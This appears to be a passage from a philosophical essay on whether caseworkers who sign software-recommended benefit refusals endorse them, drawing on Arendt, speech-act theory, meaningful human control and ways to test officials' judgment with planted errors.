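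Treating guilt as collective can protect the people who did wrong. Arendt observed that in postwar Germany innocent people declared how guilty they felt while very few of the criminals showed remorse, and she concluded that "where all are guilty, no one is". A department that announces "we all failed" after a scandal may be sincere, but the announcement doesn't identify who chose the cut-off or who ignored the complaints.

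### Obedience as support

Defendants from Nuremberg onwards argued that every organisation needs obedience and that they had only obeyed. Arendt replies that obedience is the wrong word for what adults do in politics. A leader cannot carry out anything large alone and becomes helpless if other adults refuse to take part, whereas a child who refuses to obey is helpless. In her account, one person begins an undertaking and many others join in to complete it, so those who seem to obey are supporting it. She applies this even to a strict bureaucratic hierarchy, and concludes that we should ask those who took part "Why did you support?" and never "Why did you obey?"

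This conflicts with Weber's view that an official can honourably carry out an order she disagrees with, though less severely than it seems to, because people can support different things by the same act. Arendt says that when she obeys the law she supports the constitution, which does not imply that she approves of every statute. Similarly, an official who objects to an order and then complies may support her superior's right to decide without supporting his decision.

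Arendt's claim that there is "no such thing as obedience in political and moral matters" goes too far if she means that pressure never matters. But replacing "obey" with "support" is useful with software, because a recommendation is not a command. An official who approves a recommendation supports it, sometimes literally. If the department counts every approved refusal as a correct flag, each approval given without reading the case improves the tool's record, which gives the next caseworker a reason to do the same.

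### Whether Eichmann fits the description

In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth drew on papers and recorded conversations from Eichmann's years in hiding in Argentina. She concluded that he was a committed National Socialist who believed in what he had done, and that he was playing a part when he appeared at his trial as a dull functionary. If she is right, Arendt mistook that act for his real character.

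Arendt had seen some of the Argentine material, including seventy typed pages of Eichmann's notes. She also knew he had said he would jump into his grave laughing because he had five million Jews on his conscience, which she put down to boasting. So the dispute is partly about how to read words that both sides accept as his. Luban considers another possibility, that Eichmann knew perfectly well that his work was evil and continued out of ambition. He had been a travelling salesman with middling prospects before he joined the SS, and he could have left without risking his life, but he would have become a nobody again. Luban thinks this explanation has considerable merit but neglects Eichmann's wish to be respected by respectable people.

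Arendt's idea predates Eichmann's trial. *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past* traces it to her writings just after the war, which described Nazi perpetrators as apparently normal family men who wanted a career and a good standard of living. The concept therefore doesn't rest entirely on Eichmann, but its early origin also raises the suspicion that she saw in him what she expected to see. Months before the trial, she had already written to a friend about his "bizarre vacuousness". Luban defends her by pointing out that the trial made her abandon her own earlier theory of "radical evil", which suggests she wasn't just using the case to confirm her views.

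Eichmann may have been a thoughtless ideologue, since an ideology supplies plenty of clichés, but he would still not fit the banality of evil as Arendt defined it in 1971, because her definition excludes ideological conviction. She also said that the phrase reported a fact and was not a theory, so she cannot dismiss a mistake about the fact. Her account still describes a possible kind of wrongdoer, but she would need other examples.

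Arendt's answer to the cog's excuse does not depend on Eichmann's motives, so it holds even if her portrait of him is wrong. A fanatic who says that he was replaceable has no better excuse than a careerist who says the same. The Hannah Arendt Center's *I Was Just Following Orders* (2011) reports that the historian Deborah Lipstadt found Eichmann's claim to be a "little cog" feeble. A critic of his defence can therefore agree with Arendt about the excuse without accepting her portrait of him. Her claims about obedience and rule by nobody do not depend on the portrait either.

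### From mass murder to benefit refusals

It is grotesque to compare the wrongs of a benefits office with the deportation of millions of people to their deaths. Even Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts and harmed people on a large scale, belongs to another moral category. Arendt herself would have been wary of the comparison. She says that most of the 1964 essay applies to totalitarian rule, which she distinguishes from ordinary dictatorship and still more from constitutional government.

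Some of Arendt's advice does not carry over to a benefits office. She admired people who withdrew from public life, because under the Nazis anyone who took part became implicated in crimes. A caseworker in a state with courts, elections and a union can usually do more good by staying and complaining. Arendt was scornful of officials who claimed that they had stayed to prevent something worse, since each "lesser evil" had prepared people to accept the next. A caseworker's claim to the same effect may be sound if the caseworker does prevent something. Her test of whether one could live with oneself is also much weaker here. It may stop a person from committing murder, but most people can live comfortably with having wrongly refused a few claims, particularly if they never find out which ones.

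Arendt's arguments about replaceability and support still apply to lesser wrongs, because they depend on the relation between a person and an organisation, not on how grave the wrong is. If "somebody else would have signed" is a bad excuse for a terrible act, it is also a bad excuse for a small one. But smaller harms bring less blame, and officials can reasonably be expected to sacrifice less to avoid them.

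### Whether the job produces the thoughtlessness

Arendt writes as if thoughtlessness were a trait of individuals. In the 1964 essay, she says that the line between those who want to think and those who do not cuts across all differences of class and education. Yet Formosa points out in *Thinking, Conscience and Acting in Times of Crises* that she had already treated thoughtlessness as a mass phenomenon in *The Human Condition* (1958), one that Eichmann shared with modern "jobholders". If whole populations of employees are thoughtless, their employment may be part of the cause.

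The anthropologist David Graeber offers a mechanism, which Adam Clair retells in Real Life's *Rule by Nobody*. People with little power have to spend much effort imagining how the powerful see things, because their lives depend on it, while the powerful can remain oblivious to them. Graeber thinks bureaucracies build in this inequality. A claimant who wants his money has to work out what the department wants to know from its form, whereas the caseworker can get through the day without thinking about him, and with five minutes for each file, she may have to.

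On Arendt's own principles, a heavy workload reduces an official's blame but does not remove it. A manager who chooses to give an official ninety files a day can expect her not to think about most of them, so he is responsible for a good part of her thoughtlessness as well as for the number of files. This fits Arendt's answer to the cog excuse better than her portrait of Eichmann does, because it replaces "the system" with particular people who could have arranged things differently.

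### Arendt and algorithmic government

Jun and Lee (2026) extend these ideas to decisions made with software. In *Algorithmic Governance and the Banality of Evil*, they argue that algorithmic government, like totalitarian rule, displaces personal judgment, spreads moral responsibility thinly and reduces people to functional categories. Totalitarian states did this through ideological terror, while modern administrations do it through procedure and the authority of expert knowledge. Jun and Lee say they are comparing mechanisms, not claiming that the two are morally equivalent.

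Their point about expert authority describes one of the caseworkers rather well. She approves refusals unread because she trusts the tool's record, not out of ideology or fear. Their remedy of cultivating judgment looks weaker if the job produces much of the thoughtlessness, since even a caseworker with excellent judgment will not use much of it when she has two minutes for a file.

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* raises concerns about algorithmic decisions that would remain even if designers removed every unfair bias from their systems. It contrasts these decisions with what it calls "Arendtian practices", in which people meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide together, and may bring something new into the world. It argues that algorithms are taking over places where this could happen. This criticism applies less well to automated benefit decisions, since caseworkers and claimants did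 not meet as equals before the software arrived, and the article accepts that unequal power often rules such practices out.

It also observes that if a program rejects job applicants before the interview, nobody learns how they would have done, so the program gets no feedback on its mistakes. Wrongly refusing a claim similarly produces no feedback unless the claimant appeals.

Clair is more suspicious of motives, arguing that the people who run such systems often want to give up responsibility and that an appearance of neutrality helps them do it. Because outsiders cannot see how a complicated system works, its owners can treat any failure as a reason to give it more power. He quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's reply that one need not understand a system in detail "to know that it has failed". A caseworker who can't explain the tool's statistics can still see that it has mistaken one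 brother for the other.

One could go further than any of these writers and argue that a person can be responsible only for a decision that is discrete, has an author and takes place in public. A refusal that emerges from a data feed, a cut-off and a queue of clicks may have none of these features. There would then be no culprit to find, because the process contained no act for which anyone could be responsible.

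*On Violence* lends this some support, since Arendt says there that nobody in a bureaucracy can be held responsible. But her other texts count heavily against it. She held people responsible who "never committed a crime out of their own initiative", so she did not require them to have initiated what they carried out. She treated years of steady participation, which is hardly a discrete decision, as support for a common enterprise, although she thought guilt requires a person to have done something specific. The Nazis also hid their killing behind the war, but this did not make the killers any less responsible.

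Arendt's texts do support the claim that responsibility is harder to find when decisions have no clear beginning, no name attached and no public explanation. A claimant then cannot tell whom to question, and officials can more easily avoid asking themselves what they are doing. But the people who took part are still responsible, and an investigator with access to the records could ask each of them why they supported the decision. The caseworker would be among the easiest to find, since the record of her approval includes her name and the time.

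## The difference between signing a decision and endorsing it

A caseworker's signature on a refusal shows that she approved it, but not whether she agreed with it. Endorsing a decision means adopting it as one's own, for reasons one has assessed and is ready to defend. The signature can be valid, and the refusal takes effect, even if the caseworker never endorsed it.

### What a signature commits the signer to

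In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle uses "declarations" for utterances that make themselves true, such as "You're fired" or "I resign". A declaration usually needs an institution behind it and a speaker with the right position in it, but it doesn't need any particular state of mind. A chairman who appoints a treasurer he privately distrusts has still appointed her.

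Rulings by judges and umpires both decide a matter and make a factual claim about it. If an umpire calls a runner out and the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, even if the umpire was wrong about what happened at the base. Searle holds that someone who makes such a claim expresses a belief, so a judge or an umpire can lie in giving a ruling, while a person cannot lie in declaring war.

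Refusing a man's benefit because he has claimed twice is a ruling of this mixed kind, since it both stops the money and states that he claimed twice. By Searle's reasoning, the caseworker who believed the brother's letter lied when she signed. The caseworker who never opened the file did not quite lie, since she had no contrary belief, but she expressed a belief she did not have.

*Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) compares two views of what people commit themselves to when they assert something. C. S. Peirce took the signed affidavit as his model. On his view, the speaker becomes liable to a penalty if the assertion proves untrue, even if the only penalty is a loss of credibility. Robert Brandom thinks the speaker undertakes to justify the assertion if it is properly challenged, and licenses others to rely on it. Both explain the commitment by the rules of a social practice,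 not by what the speaker privately thinks, and on both it lasts until the speaker withdraws the assertion.

Shapiro prefers Brandom's kind of view, partly because a person can accept a penalty without owing anyone reasons. A detective who promises to eat his hat if Smith turns out to be innocent may not have to explain why he thinks Smith is guilty, and can perhaps say "Just wait and you'll see." A benefits official can't say that to a claimant. If she told him to appeal and promised to accept a reprimand if she lost, she would be giving him Peirce's guarantee when he was entitled to reasons. Brandom's point about licences also matters, because once she has signed, a housing office or a fraud investigator may treat the duplicate claim as established, assuming that somebody looked at it.

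### Accepting without believing

Endorsing a decision cannot simply mean believing it is right, because officials often have to decide when they are unsure. Suppose the regulations require dated evidence, and the brother's letter has no date. The caseworker might suspect the claimant is honest and still be right to treat his explanation as unproven.

Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* adapts a distinction from L. Jonathan Cohen, between belief and acceptance, that fits this situation. Belief is a disposition that includes a tendency to feel that something is so, and nobody can acquire it just by deciding to. Acceptance is voluntary. A person who accepts a proposition adopts a policy of reasoning from it, "whether or not one feels it to be true", in Cohen's words. In one of Alston's examples, the captain of an American football team's defence thinks the other side will probably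 send a runner through the middle. He isn't sure, but he has to position his players, so he accepts that the run is coming and lines them up to meet it.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that a person can reasonably accept something in one context and not in another, and that such acceptance is neither pretence nor mere supposition. The caseworker could accept that the claim is a duplicate when deciding on the benefit, but not when a prosecutor asks her whether the man committed fraud.

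So endorsement requires an official to accept a decision on grounds she has assessed, but not to feel certain of it. This is more practical than requiring belief, since a department cannot order its staff to believe things. The caseworker who believed the letter and signed anyway does not meet this requirement. To accept the refusal against her own belief, she needed a reason that bore on the claim, such as a rule of evidence, but she signed because she did not want to ask her supervisor. The caseworker who clicked without reading does not meet it either. Alston remarks that an acceptance that had no effect on a person's later thinking would have no point, and this caseworker moved on to the next file with no view about the man that she could reason from.

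### Five conditions for endorsement

An official endorses a decision if she meets five conditions:

1. **Power to refuse.** She can withhold her signature at a cost that others could reasonably expect her to bear.
2. **Access to the grounds.** She can see the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind them, and has time to read them.
3. **Understanding.** She knows enough to tell whether the grounds support the decision.
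4. **Responsiveness.** She would have refused to sign if the grounds had failed.
5. **Readiness to answer.** She is prepared to defend the decision to the person it affects, using the reasons on which she acted.

A department can provide the first three, but the last two depend on what the official does with them.

The list overlaps with one by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person who oversees an AI system needs causal power, knowledge of the situation, self-control and intentions that fit the role to reliably reduce its risks, and that the first three are enough to make her morally responsible. But she can have all these capacities and fail to use them on a particular file, and she can reduce risk without justifying anything to a claimant. To endorse a decision, she must have used her capacities on it and be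 willing to account for it.

The power to refuse is the condition most open to doubt, because people, like Frankfurt's Jones, can wholeheartedly endorse things they could not have prevented. The condition therefore requires only that the official could have withheld her own signature. If the caseworker agrees with denying the claim, she can endorse the denial even though her supervisor would have blocked any other result. The claimant cares more about whether the caseworker can change the result. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Asking a supervisor who always says no is also a pseudo-option.

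Taking away someone's choice may also affect how she sees her part in the outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that ended in a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings do not settle who was responsible, but an official who has them seems unlikely to look hard for errors.

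An official can have access to evidence without understanding it. If she cannot read the language of the brother's letter, for example, she cannot assess it. To understand a duplicate flag, she needs to know what it means and what sort of evidence would show it to be wrong, but not how the tool calculates it. If the tool gives her only a probability of fraud, she has no grounds to assess, however good her training.

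An official may assess the grounds for a decision, and be able to repeat them, without being ready to answer for it. Suppose she reads the file, agrees with the refusal for good reasons, and then tells the claimant on the telephone that the computer decided. She has judged his case but disowned the judgment. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that a person is still entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct how the system weighed his case. Every official who signs therefore owes an answer, including those who are not ready to give one.

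### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza test control by whether the process behind a person's behaviour responds to reasons. They also require that process to be her own, so she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent her for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn these two requirements into tests for arrangements in which people act through machines. They had autonomous weapons in mind, but intended the tests to apply more widely.

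Their first test, tracking, requires the behaviour of the whole arrangement to vary with the relevant human reasons and facts. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their illustration, a television viewer sees Roger Federer win a match point against Rafael Nadal and concludes that Federer is this year's Wimbledon champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

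A caseworker who approves every flag unread signs the decision without endorsing it, even when the flag is right. If she refuses a fraudulent claim this way, she would also have refused an honest claim that had been flagged.

Software can fail the test as well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was relying on snow in the background. The rule about shared addresses has the same weakness. A shared address often goes with a duplicate claim, but the rule can mistake the claims of two brothers in one flat for duplicates, just as the classifier can mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

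The second test is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and also that others may hold her responsible for those effects. The test fails if two people each understand only one of these things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but think the weapon is better than it is. The same can easily happen in a benefits department. The analyst knows that the address rule goes wrong with relatives but assumes that officials check, while the caseworker knows that she is responsible for the refusals but assumes that the analyst solved the problem.

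Unlike the five conditions, which assess the person who signs, tracking and tracing assess the whole arrangement. A department could pass both tests without the caseworker endorsing anything, because the relevant reasons may belong to designers or legislators, and the person with the required understanding may work anywhere along the chain. Neither the tests nor the conditions guarantee a good decision, since a cruel official who reads every file and refuses with conviction does endorse her refusals.

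The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), helps explain why it matters that a person responds. He separates reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which requires a commitment to getting the world right and not just to processing a description of it. "Two claims, one address" is such a description, and someone who cares about the two men behind it will want to know whether it is accurate.

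The distinction does not depend on who notices more, since a current language model could read the letter and point out the brother. Smith's contrast applies to officials too, because a caseworker who works through flags without caring whether they are true is only reckoning, as the computer is.

### The four caseworkers

The four versions of the caseworker who refused the man with the letter compare as follows.

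| Caseworker | Power to refuse | Access to the grounds | Understanding | Responsiveness | Readiness to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | Yes | Yes, but unused | Yes, but unused | No | No |
| Relied on the tool's record | Yes | Yes, but unused | Yes, but unused | Only to the tool's record | Only for trusting the tool |
| Read and agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
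| Read and disagreed | Depends on the cost | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The entries for access are generous, because a department can show that the caseworker had access to each file without showing that she had time to read all ninety.

Only the caseworker who read and agreed comes close to endorsing the refusal. She was wrong about the letter, but people can adopt a mistaken decision as their own. If better evidence, such as a date and a signature on the letter, would have changed her mind, she was responding to the claimant's own reasons. The flag may still have made her hold the letter to a higher standard than she otherwise would have, and to that extent her endorsement is weaker. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to respond to strong reasons in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, not in all of them, so some automation bias is compatible with endorsement, though nobody can say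 exactly how much.

The caseworker who disagreed thought the grounds had failed and signed anyway, so there is no need to imagine what she would have done if they had. She understood the case better than any of the others but was the furthest from endorsing the result.

### Trusting a well-tested tool

The caseworker who relied on the tool's record is the hardest to classify. She exercised some judgment, because she checked how often the flags prove right and would presumably have stopped relying on them if only 60 in 100 did. People routinely rely on instruments, and nobody expects a nurse to confirm a thermometer reading by feeling the patient's forehead.

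Relying on a tool can be a real judgment if the official meets the five conditions for that tool. She must be free not to use it, be able to see its test results, understand which kinds of case the tests covered, be prepared to stop using it if the results get worse, and be willing to defend her reliance on it. Much everyday trust in tools doesn't meet these conditions. For example, an official who follows a tool because her department bought it has made no judgment about it.

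An overall success rate can also be misleading. Suppose that of every 100 flags, ten involve relatives at the same address, and four of those ten are wrong. Only one of the other ninety is wrong. The tool is then right 95% of the time overall and about 99% of the time for most claimants, but only 60% of the time for people like the man with the letter. An official who knew this would have good reason to trust most flags and equally good reason to open his file.

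Even if the figures were the same for every group, the caseworker would have difficulty justifying the decision to the claimant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the outcome and cannot blame the coin. But that person can't give any reason why heads was the right answer. The caseworker can at least give the reason that flags like his are usually right. The claimant will reply that his flag is wrong and that his brother's letter explains why. On Brandom's view, she must then answer the challenge or withdraw her claim, and she cannot answer it without reading the letter.

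The letter was in the file before she signed, so he had already made his challenge, and her general trust in the tool did not answer it. If a claimant's file contains nothing that contradicts the flag, her trust may well be enough until he produces something that does. A tool's good record can therefore justify an official in not weighing every file at length, but not in ignoring whether a file contains contrary evidence. Another program might check for such evidence, if somebody had tested it on letters like this one.

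Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which pilots normally defer to in an emergency because they have only a split second to react. A pilot is supposed to check beforehand, or have others check for him, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and the system later stops him from doing so, his responsibility traces back to that neglect. If he did check, or reasonably relied on inspectors who let him down, responsibility may trace back to the inspectors. Designers also have a duty to build systems that users can check in this way. The caseworker's position differs because someone chose to allow only two minutes for each decision, though nothing about a benefit claim requires that pace.

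The caseworker may also be the wrong person to judge the tool if she can't see its test results or change the terms of its use. Baum and colleagues write about AI agents that take dozens of actions an hour, such as a program that handles a professor's correspondence. Reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent. They propose that the person in charge set out the agent's purposes and limits in advance, including when it must hand a matter back to her, and then inspect what it did and revise her instructions. A benefits manager could similarly require that any claim with a letter from a relative go to an official who has time to read the letter. The judgment about the tool would then be the manager's.

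Baum and colleagues think that the person who sets the terms must answer for harm within her area of responsibility even if she set them well. They defend this against the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people are not answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against it. Following their co-author Maximilian Kiener, they reply that people also have an earlier opportunity, when they can take precautions. A manager who tested the tool carefully took that opportunity and may be able to justify or excuse what happened, but the man with the letter can still ask her to do so.

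This rule seems right for managers, who can choose which precautions to take, but it would be harsh on a caseworker whose only precaution was to read faster.

### What the claimant is owed

Suppose the manager's judgment about the tool is excellent and the refusal is correct. Some philosophers think that the claimant may still have a complaint. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues for this in cases where one person already has duties towards another, as a judge has towards a defendant or a doctor towards a patient. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

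1. People are entitled to recognition respect, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall described as the respect due to someone simply as a person.
2. When an official decides something that may change a person's life, respecting him requires someone to appreciate what is at stake for him and to take on the decision as her own.
3. A program cannot do this, and an official who only passes on its output does not do it.
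4. A person who receives such a decision is therefore wronged, even if human experts would have decided the same.

Susienka thinks someone has to bear the weight of a decision even when it is correct, and she is less concerned with finding someone to blame for mistakes. She doubts that an official's signature is enough, because officials face pressure to go along with the system. She would let public debate settle which decisions are serious enough to carry a right to a human decision. A decision that takes away someone's only income seems a fair candidate.

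She argues, in part, that statistical judgments treat people as kinds. "I deserve a judgment about my case", she writes, and she adds that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The second remark goes too far, since a doctor does learn something about a patient from a positive result on a reliable test. But the first remark doesn't depend on the second, because a person may reasonably want an official to consider what his file contains as well as how often similar files turn out to be fraudulent.

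The natural reply is that accuracy matters more. Most claimants would rather have the money than the respectful attention of someone who wrongly refuses it. Suppose the tool alone gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong, and conscientious officials without it get 80 wrong. Choosing the officials means that 30 more people receive the wrong decision so that all 1,000 can have a person bear the weight of theirs. That choice would be hard to defend to the 30. Susienka accepts some of this, allowing that using AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone who has suffered from biased officials might prefer a machine.

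When the two aims conflict over a person's income, accuracy should usually win. The caseworker who believed the letter may have felt the full seriousness of what she was doing and slept badly afterwards, but the man still lost his benefit. An official who bears the weight of a decision helps the person affected mainly if she is also prepared to change it.

The conflict is also less common than the example suggests, because officials can follow the tool in some cases and not in others. A department could automate payments and require endorsement only for refusals, so that attention goes to the people with the most to lose. A right to an accurate system also gives a claimant no recourse when the system is wrong about him. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, complains that work on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who operates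 the system and neglects whether the person judged can understand and question the decision. A claimant needs someone who can understand his objection and act on it, and an official who has endorsed the refusal is much better placed to do so than one who has only signed it.

### Two officials who agree with the tool equally often

Managers often want to know whether their officials are exercising judgment, and the easiest measure is how often the officials agree with the tool. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 recommendations to pay or refuse, and 50 of them are wrong. One official overrides 30 recommendations, correcting 20 errors but turning ten right recommendations into wrong decisions. That leaves 50 − 20 + 10 = 40 wrong decisions.

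A second official overrides 30 recommendations at random. Since 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she can expect to correct 1.5 errors and reverse 28.5 recommendations that were right. On average she leaves 50 − 1.5 + 28.5 = 77 wrong decisions. A third official never overrides anything.

| Official | Agreement with the tool | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions left | Catch rate |
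|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 20 | 10 | 40 | 40% |
| Random | 97% | 1.5 | 28.5 | 77 | 3% |
| Never overrides | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The careful official and the random one agree with the tool equally often, so a manager who looked only at agreement rates could not tell them apart. She might even prefer the random official to the one who never overrides it, although the random official leaves 27 more people with the wrong decision.

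If the tool makes *E* errors and an official overrides *k* recommendations, of which *c* were wrong, the number of wrong decisions left is *E* + *k* − 2*c*. Her overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are correct. If the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and she overrides 30 recommendations, her agreement rate is 97 per cent, but the number of wrong decisions can be anywhere from 20, if every override corrects an error, to 80, if none does. Similarly, Tschiatschek and colleagues found in an experiment on a benchmark dataset that an official who could change only a limited number of recommendations still had a significant effect on the results.

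The catch rate, the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the official corrects, comes much closer to measuring judgment, but it is also misleading on its own. An official who overrides every recommendation has a catch rate of 100 per cent and gets 950 cases wrong. A manager therefore also needs to know how many correct recommendations the official overrides.

### Testing with planted errors

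In live work nobody knows which 50 recommendations are wrong, but a manager can plant errors and count how many officials catch. She takes cases whose right outcome she knows, such as refusals that a tribunal has overturned, removes the names, attaches the wrong recommendation and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The software intercepts each planted case before a decision reaches a real person. The share of planted errors that officials correct is an estimate of their catch rate. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage.

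Responsiveness concerns what an official would have done if the grounds for a decision had failed. The test bears on this directly, because a planted error is a case in which they have failed. The manager should also plant some correct recommendations that look suspicious, because an official who knows that the queue contains planted errors may start to override too many recommendations.

Estimating an official's catch rate takes a fairly large number of planted errors. One a day gives about 20 in a working month. If she catches eight of them, her estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20 and 60 per cent. If she catches the same share of 100 planted errors over five months, the range narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent.

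Variations on the test can separate different failures. The manager can give some officials a file with the brother's letter and others the same file without it. If both groups refuse equally often, the letter is making no difference. She can also flag the file for some officials and not for others, to see whether the flag makes them harder to persuade. This would not establish whether the caseworker who read and agreed would have trusted the letter without the flag, but it would show how often officials like her trust it when there is no flag.

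Planted errors measure real performance only if they resemble real errors. Decisions that tribunals have overturned come from people who appealed, and their errors may be easier to spot than those nobody contests. Officials may also learn to recognise planted cases, or become more alert when such cases are frequent. It seems fair to tell staff that tests take place but not which cases are tests.

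A good catch rate doesn't prove endorsement either. An official can spot errors reliably and still blame the computer when a claimant rings up, so the manager would also have to ask her to explain some of her approvals. Paperwork is a poor substitute for either check. Baum and colleagues warn that written instructions and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies the rules without affecting what the system does.

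A low catch rate may have little to do with the caseworkers' character. Before drawing conclusions about them, the manager could repeat the test with thirty files a day instead of ninety. If the same caseworkers then catch most of the planted errors, they were able to judge the claims all along but needed more time.

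## Excuses for not judging, and who else is to blame

An official who has signed off on a decision without judging it usually says that she did not know, that she had no time, that she was entitled to trust the tool, that somebody told her to sign, or that someone else would have signed anyway. Each excuse appears below as an argument, with its weakest premise in italics.

### "I did not know"

The caseworker who never opened the file did not know about the brother's letter. *People are not to blame for what they do out of ignorance.* So she is not to blame for refusing an honest man.

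That premise is too simple, because people can be to blame for their ignorance. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor had failed to read the journals that would have warned him, which Smith calls the benighting act. He then turned up the oxygen, believing it was good for the child, which she calls the unwitting act. He is plainly to blame for neglecting the journals, but it is less clear that he is also to blame for the treatment, since he was doing his best when he gave it. If he is not to blame for the treatment, a colleague who neglected the same journals but never treated such a baby is just as blameworthy as he is.

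The doctor may have forgotten the journals by the time he treats the baby. But the caseworker refuses the claim within a few seconds, without opening the file. She knows as she clicks that she has not looked, so she can hardly say she was doing her best for the man.

Gideon Rosen drew a much more sweeping conclusion from culpable ignorance in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

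1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for the ignorance.
2. She is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure for which she is to blame, such as not asking a question.
3. If she did not realise that this failure was wrong, the same test applies to that ignorance, and so on back.
4. The regress stops only where she did something that she knew at the time to be wrong, all things considered.
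5. Nobody can be confident that a person did this, because someone who acts against her better judgment looks much like someone who has talked herself out of it.

Rosen concludes that confident blame is hardly ever justified. Suppose a trainer told the caseworker in her first week that nobody opens flagged files. She believed him, as new employees do, and has never since thought she was doing anything wrong. If we trace her ignorance back through her training, we find no moment when she knowingly did wrong.

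William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that the regress can stop earlier, at a failure that comes from laziness, overconfidence or indifference, if others could reasonably have expected the person to do better. Elizabeth Harman disputes the first premise. She thinks ignorance of the facts may excuse someone but ignorance of morality does not, since a person who knows what she is doing to others and sees nothing wrong in it cares too little about them. Rosen could ask both critics how anyone can be at fault for a character she did not choose. FitzPatrick's reply still seems strong when the person holds an office, because what others may expect of her is then fairly definite. The department gave the caseworker a file for each claimant, and its purpose was obvious. If the trainer told her to ignore it, she is less to blame and he bears some of the blame.

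Ignorance in an organisation often comes from the division of labour. David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argued in *Moral Responsibility in the Age of Bureaucracy* (1992) that bureaucracies break up knowledge so thoroughly that many employees can contribute to a serious wrong without any of them knowing enough to be guilty of it. Because an employee can foresee this when she joins, they hold that she has duties to inquire into what her work contributes to and to pass on what she learns. Unlimited duties of this kind would bring a department to a halt, so presumably they vary with the harm at stake, the warning signs and the effort of asking. For the man with the letter, the harm was the loss of his income, and finding out would have taken a few minutes' reading.

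### "I had no time"

The caseworker had an average of five minutes for each claim, and nobody has to do the impossible. *In the time she had, she could only approve the refusals unread.*

She could not study all ninety files in her 450 minutes. But suppose she needs one minute per file to see whether it contains anything from the claimant that contradicts the flag. Checking all ninety would take 90 minutes and leave her 360. If 18 files contain something, she has twenty minutes for each. Lack of time therefore does not excuse her for leaving them all closed.

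With 450 flags a day, she would have one minute for each and no time left for any letters she found. She would still have to explain why she signed. Lack of time is a reason for leaving a claim undecided, and she could have sent the remaining files back with a note saying that nobody had examined them. But an honest claimant may then go unpaid while he waits, and her manager may punish her for the backlog. A caseworker under that much pressure may be blameless for signing, but she should at least tell someone that she is signing files she hasn't read.

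### "I was entitled to trust the tool"

The department tested the tool before it bought it, and an official may rely on work that others have done properly. *Her job allowed her to treat the tool's output as finished work.*

Whether officials may rely on an earlier step depends on their place in the process. A clerk who stops the payments after the caseworker has signed may treat her refusals as settled, and could not do his job otherwise. But the department put the caseworker between the tool and the claimant because the tool sometimes goes wrong, so she cannot rely on it for what she is there to check. She would have a much better excuse if the department had told her that another team compares every flag with the file, even if that team had never done so.

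### "I was told to"

Her manager told staff to follow the tool, and officials should do what their superiors tell them. *Whoever gives an instruction takes over responsibility for everything that follows from it.*

People who use this excuse may mean that somebody with the authority to decide had decided. That is Weber's defence of obedience, which covers only an official who has objected first. Or they may mean that they would have suffered for refusing, an excuse whose strength depends on how the threat compares with the harm. Fear of losing her job partly excuses a caseworker for signing a denial that an appeal can soon reverse. It excuses her less if she knows that the applicant will lose his home before the appeal is decided. Neither excuse is available to an official who raised no objection and faced no threat.

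### "Someone else would have signed"

If she had declined to sign, a colleague would have approved the same refusal. *A person is to blame only for what would have gone better without her.*

Arendt rejected this premise in her answer to the cog argument. It also implies, oddly, that the more caseworkers are willing to refuse an honest man, the less any of them is to blame, because if twenty would each have signed, each can point to the other nineteen. The claim that someone else would have signed is often doubtful too. If one colleague in five opens the files, the man had a one-in-five chance of reaching somebody who would have seen the letter.

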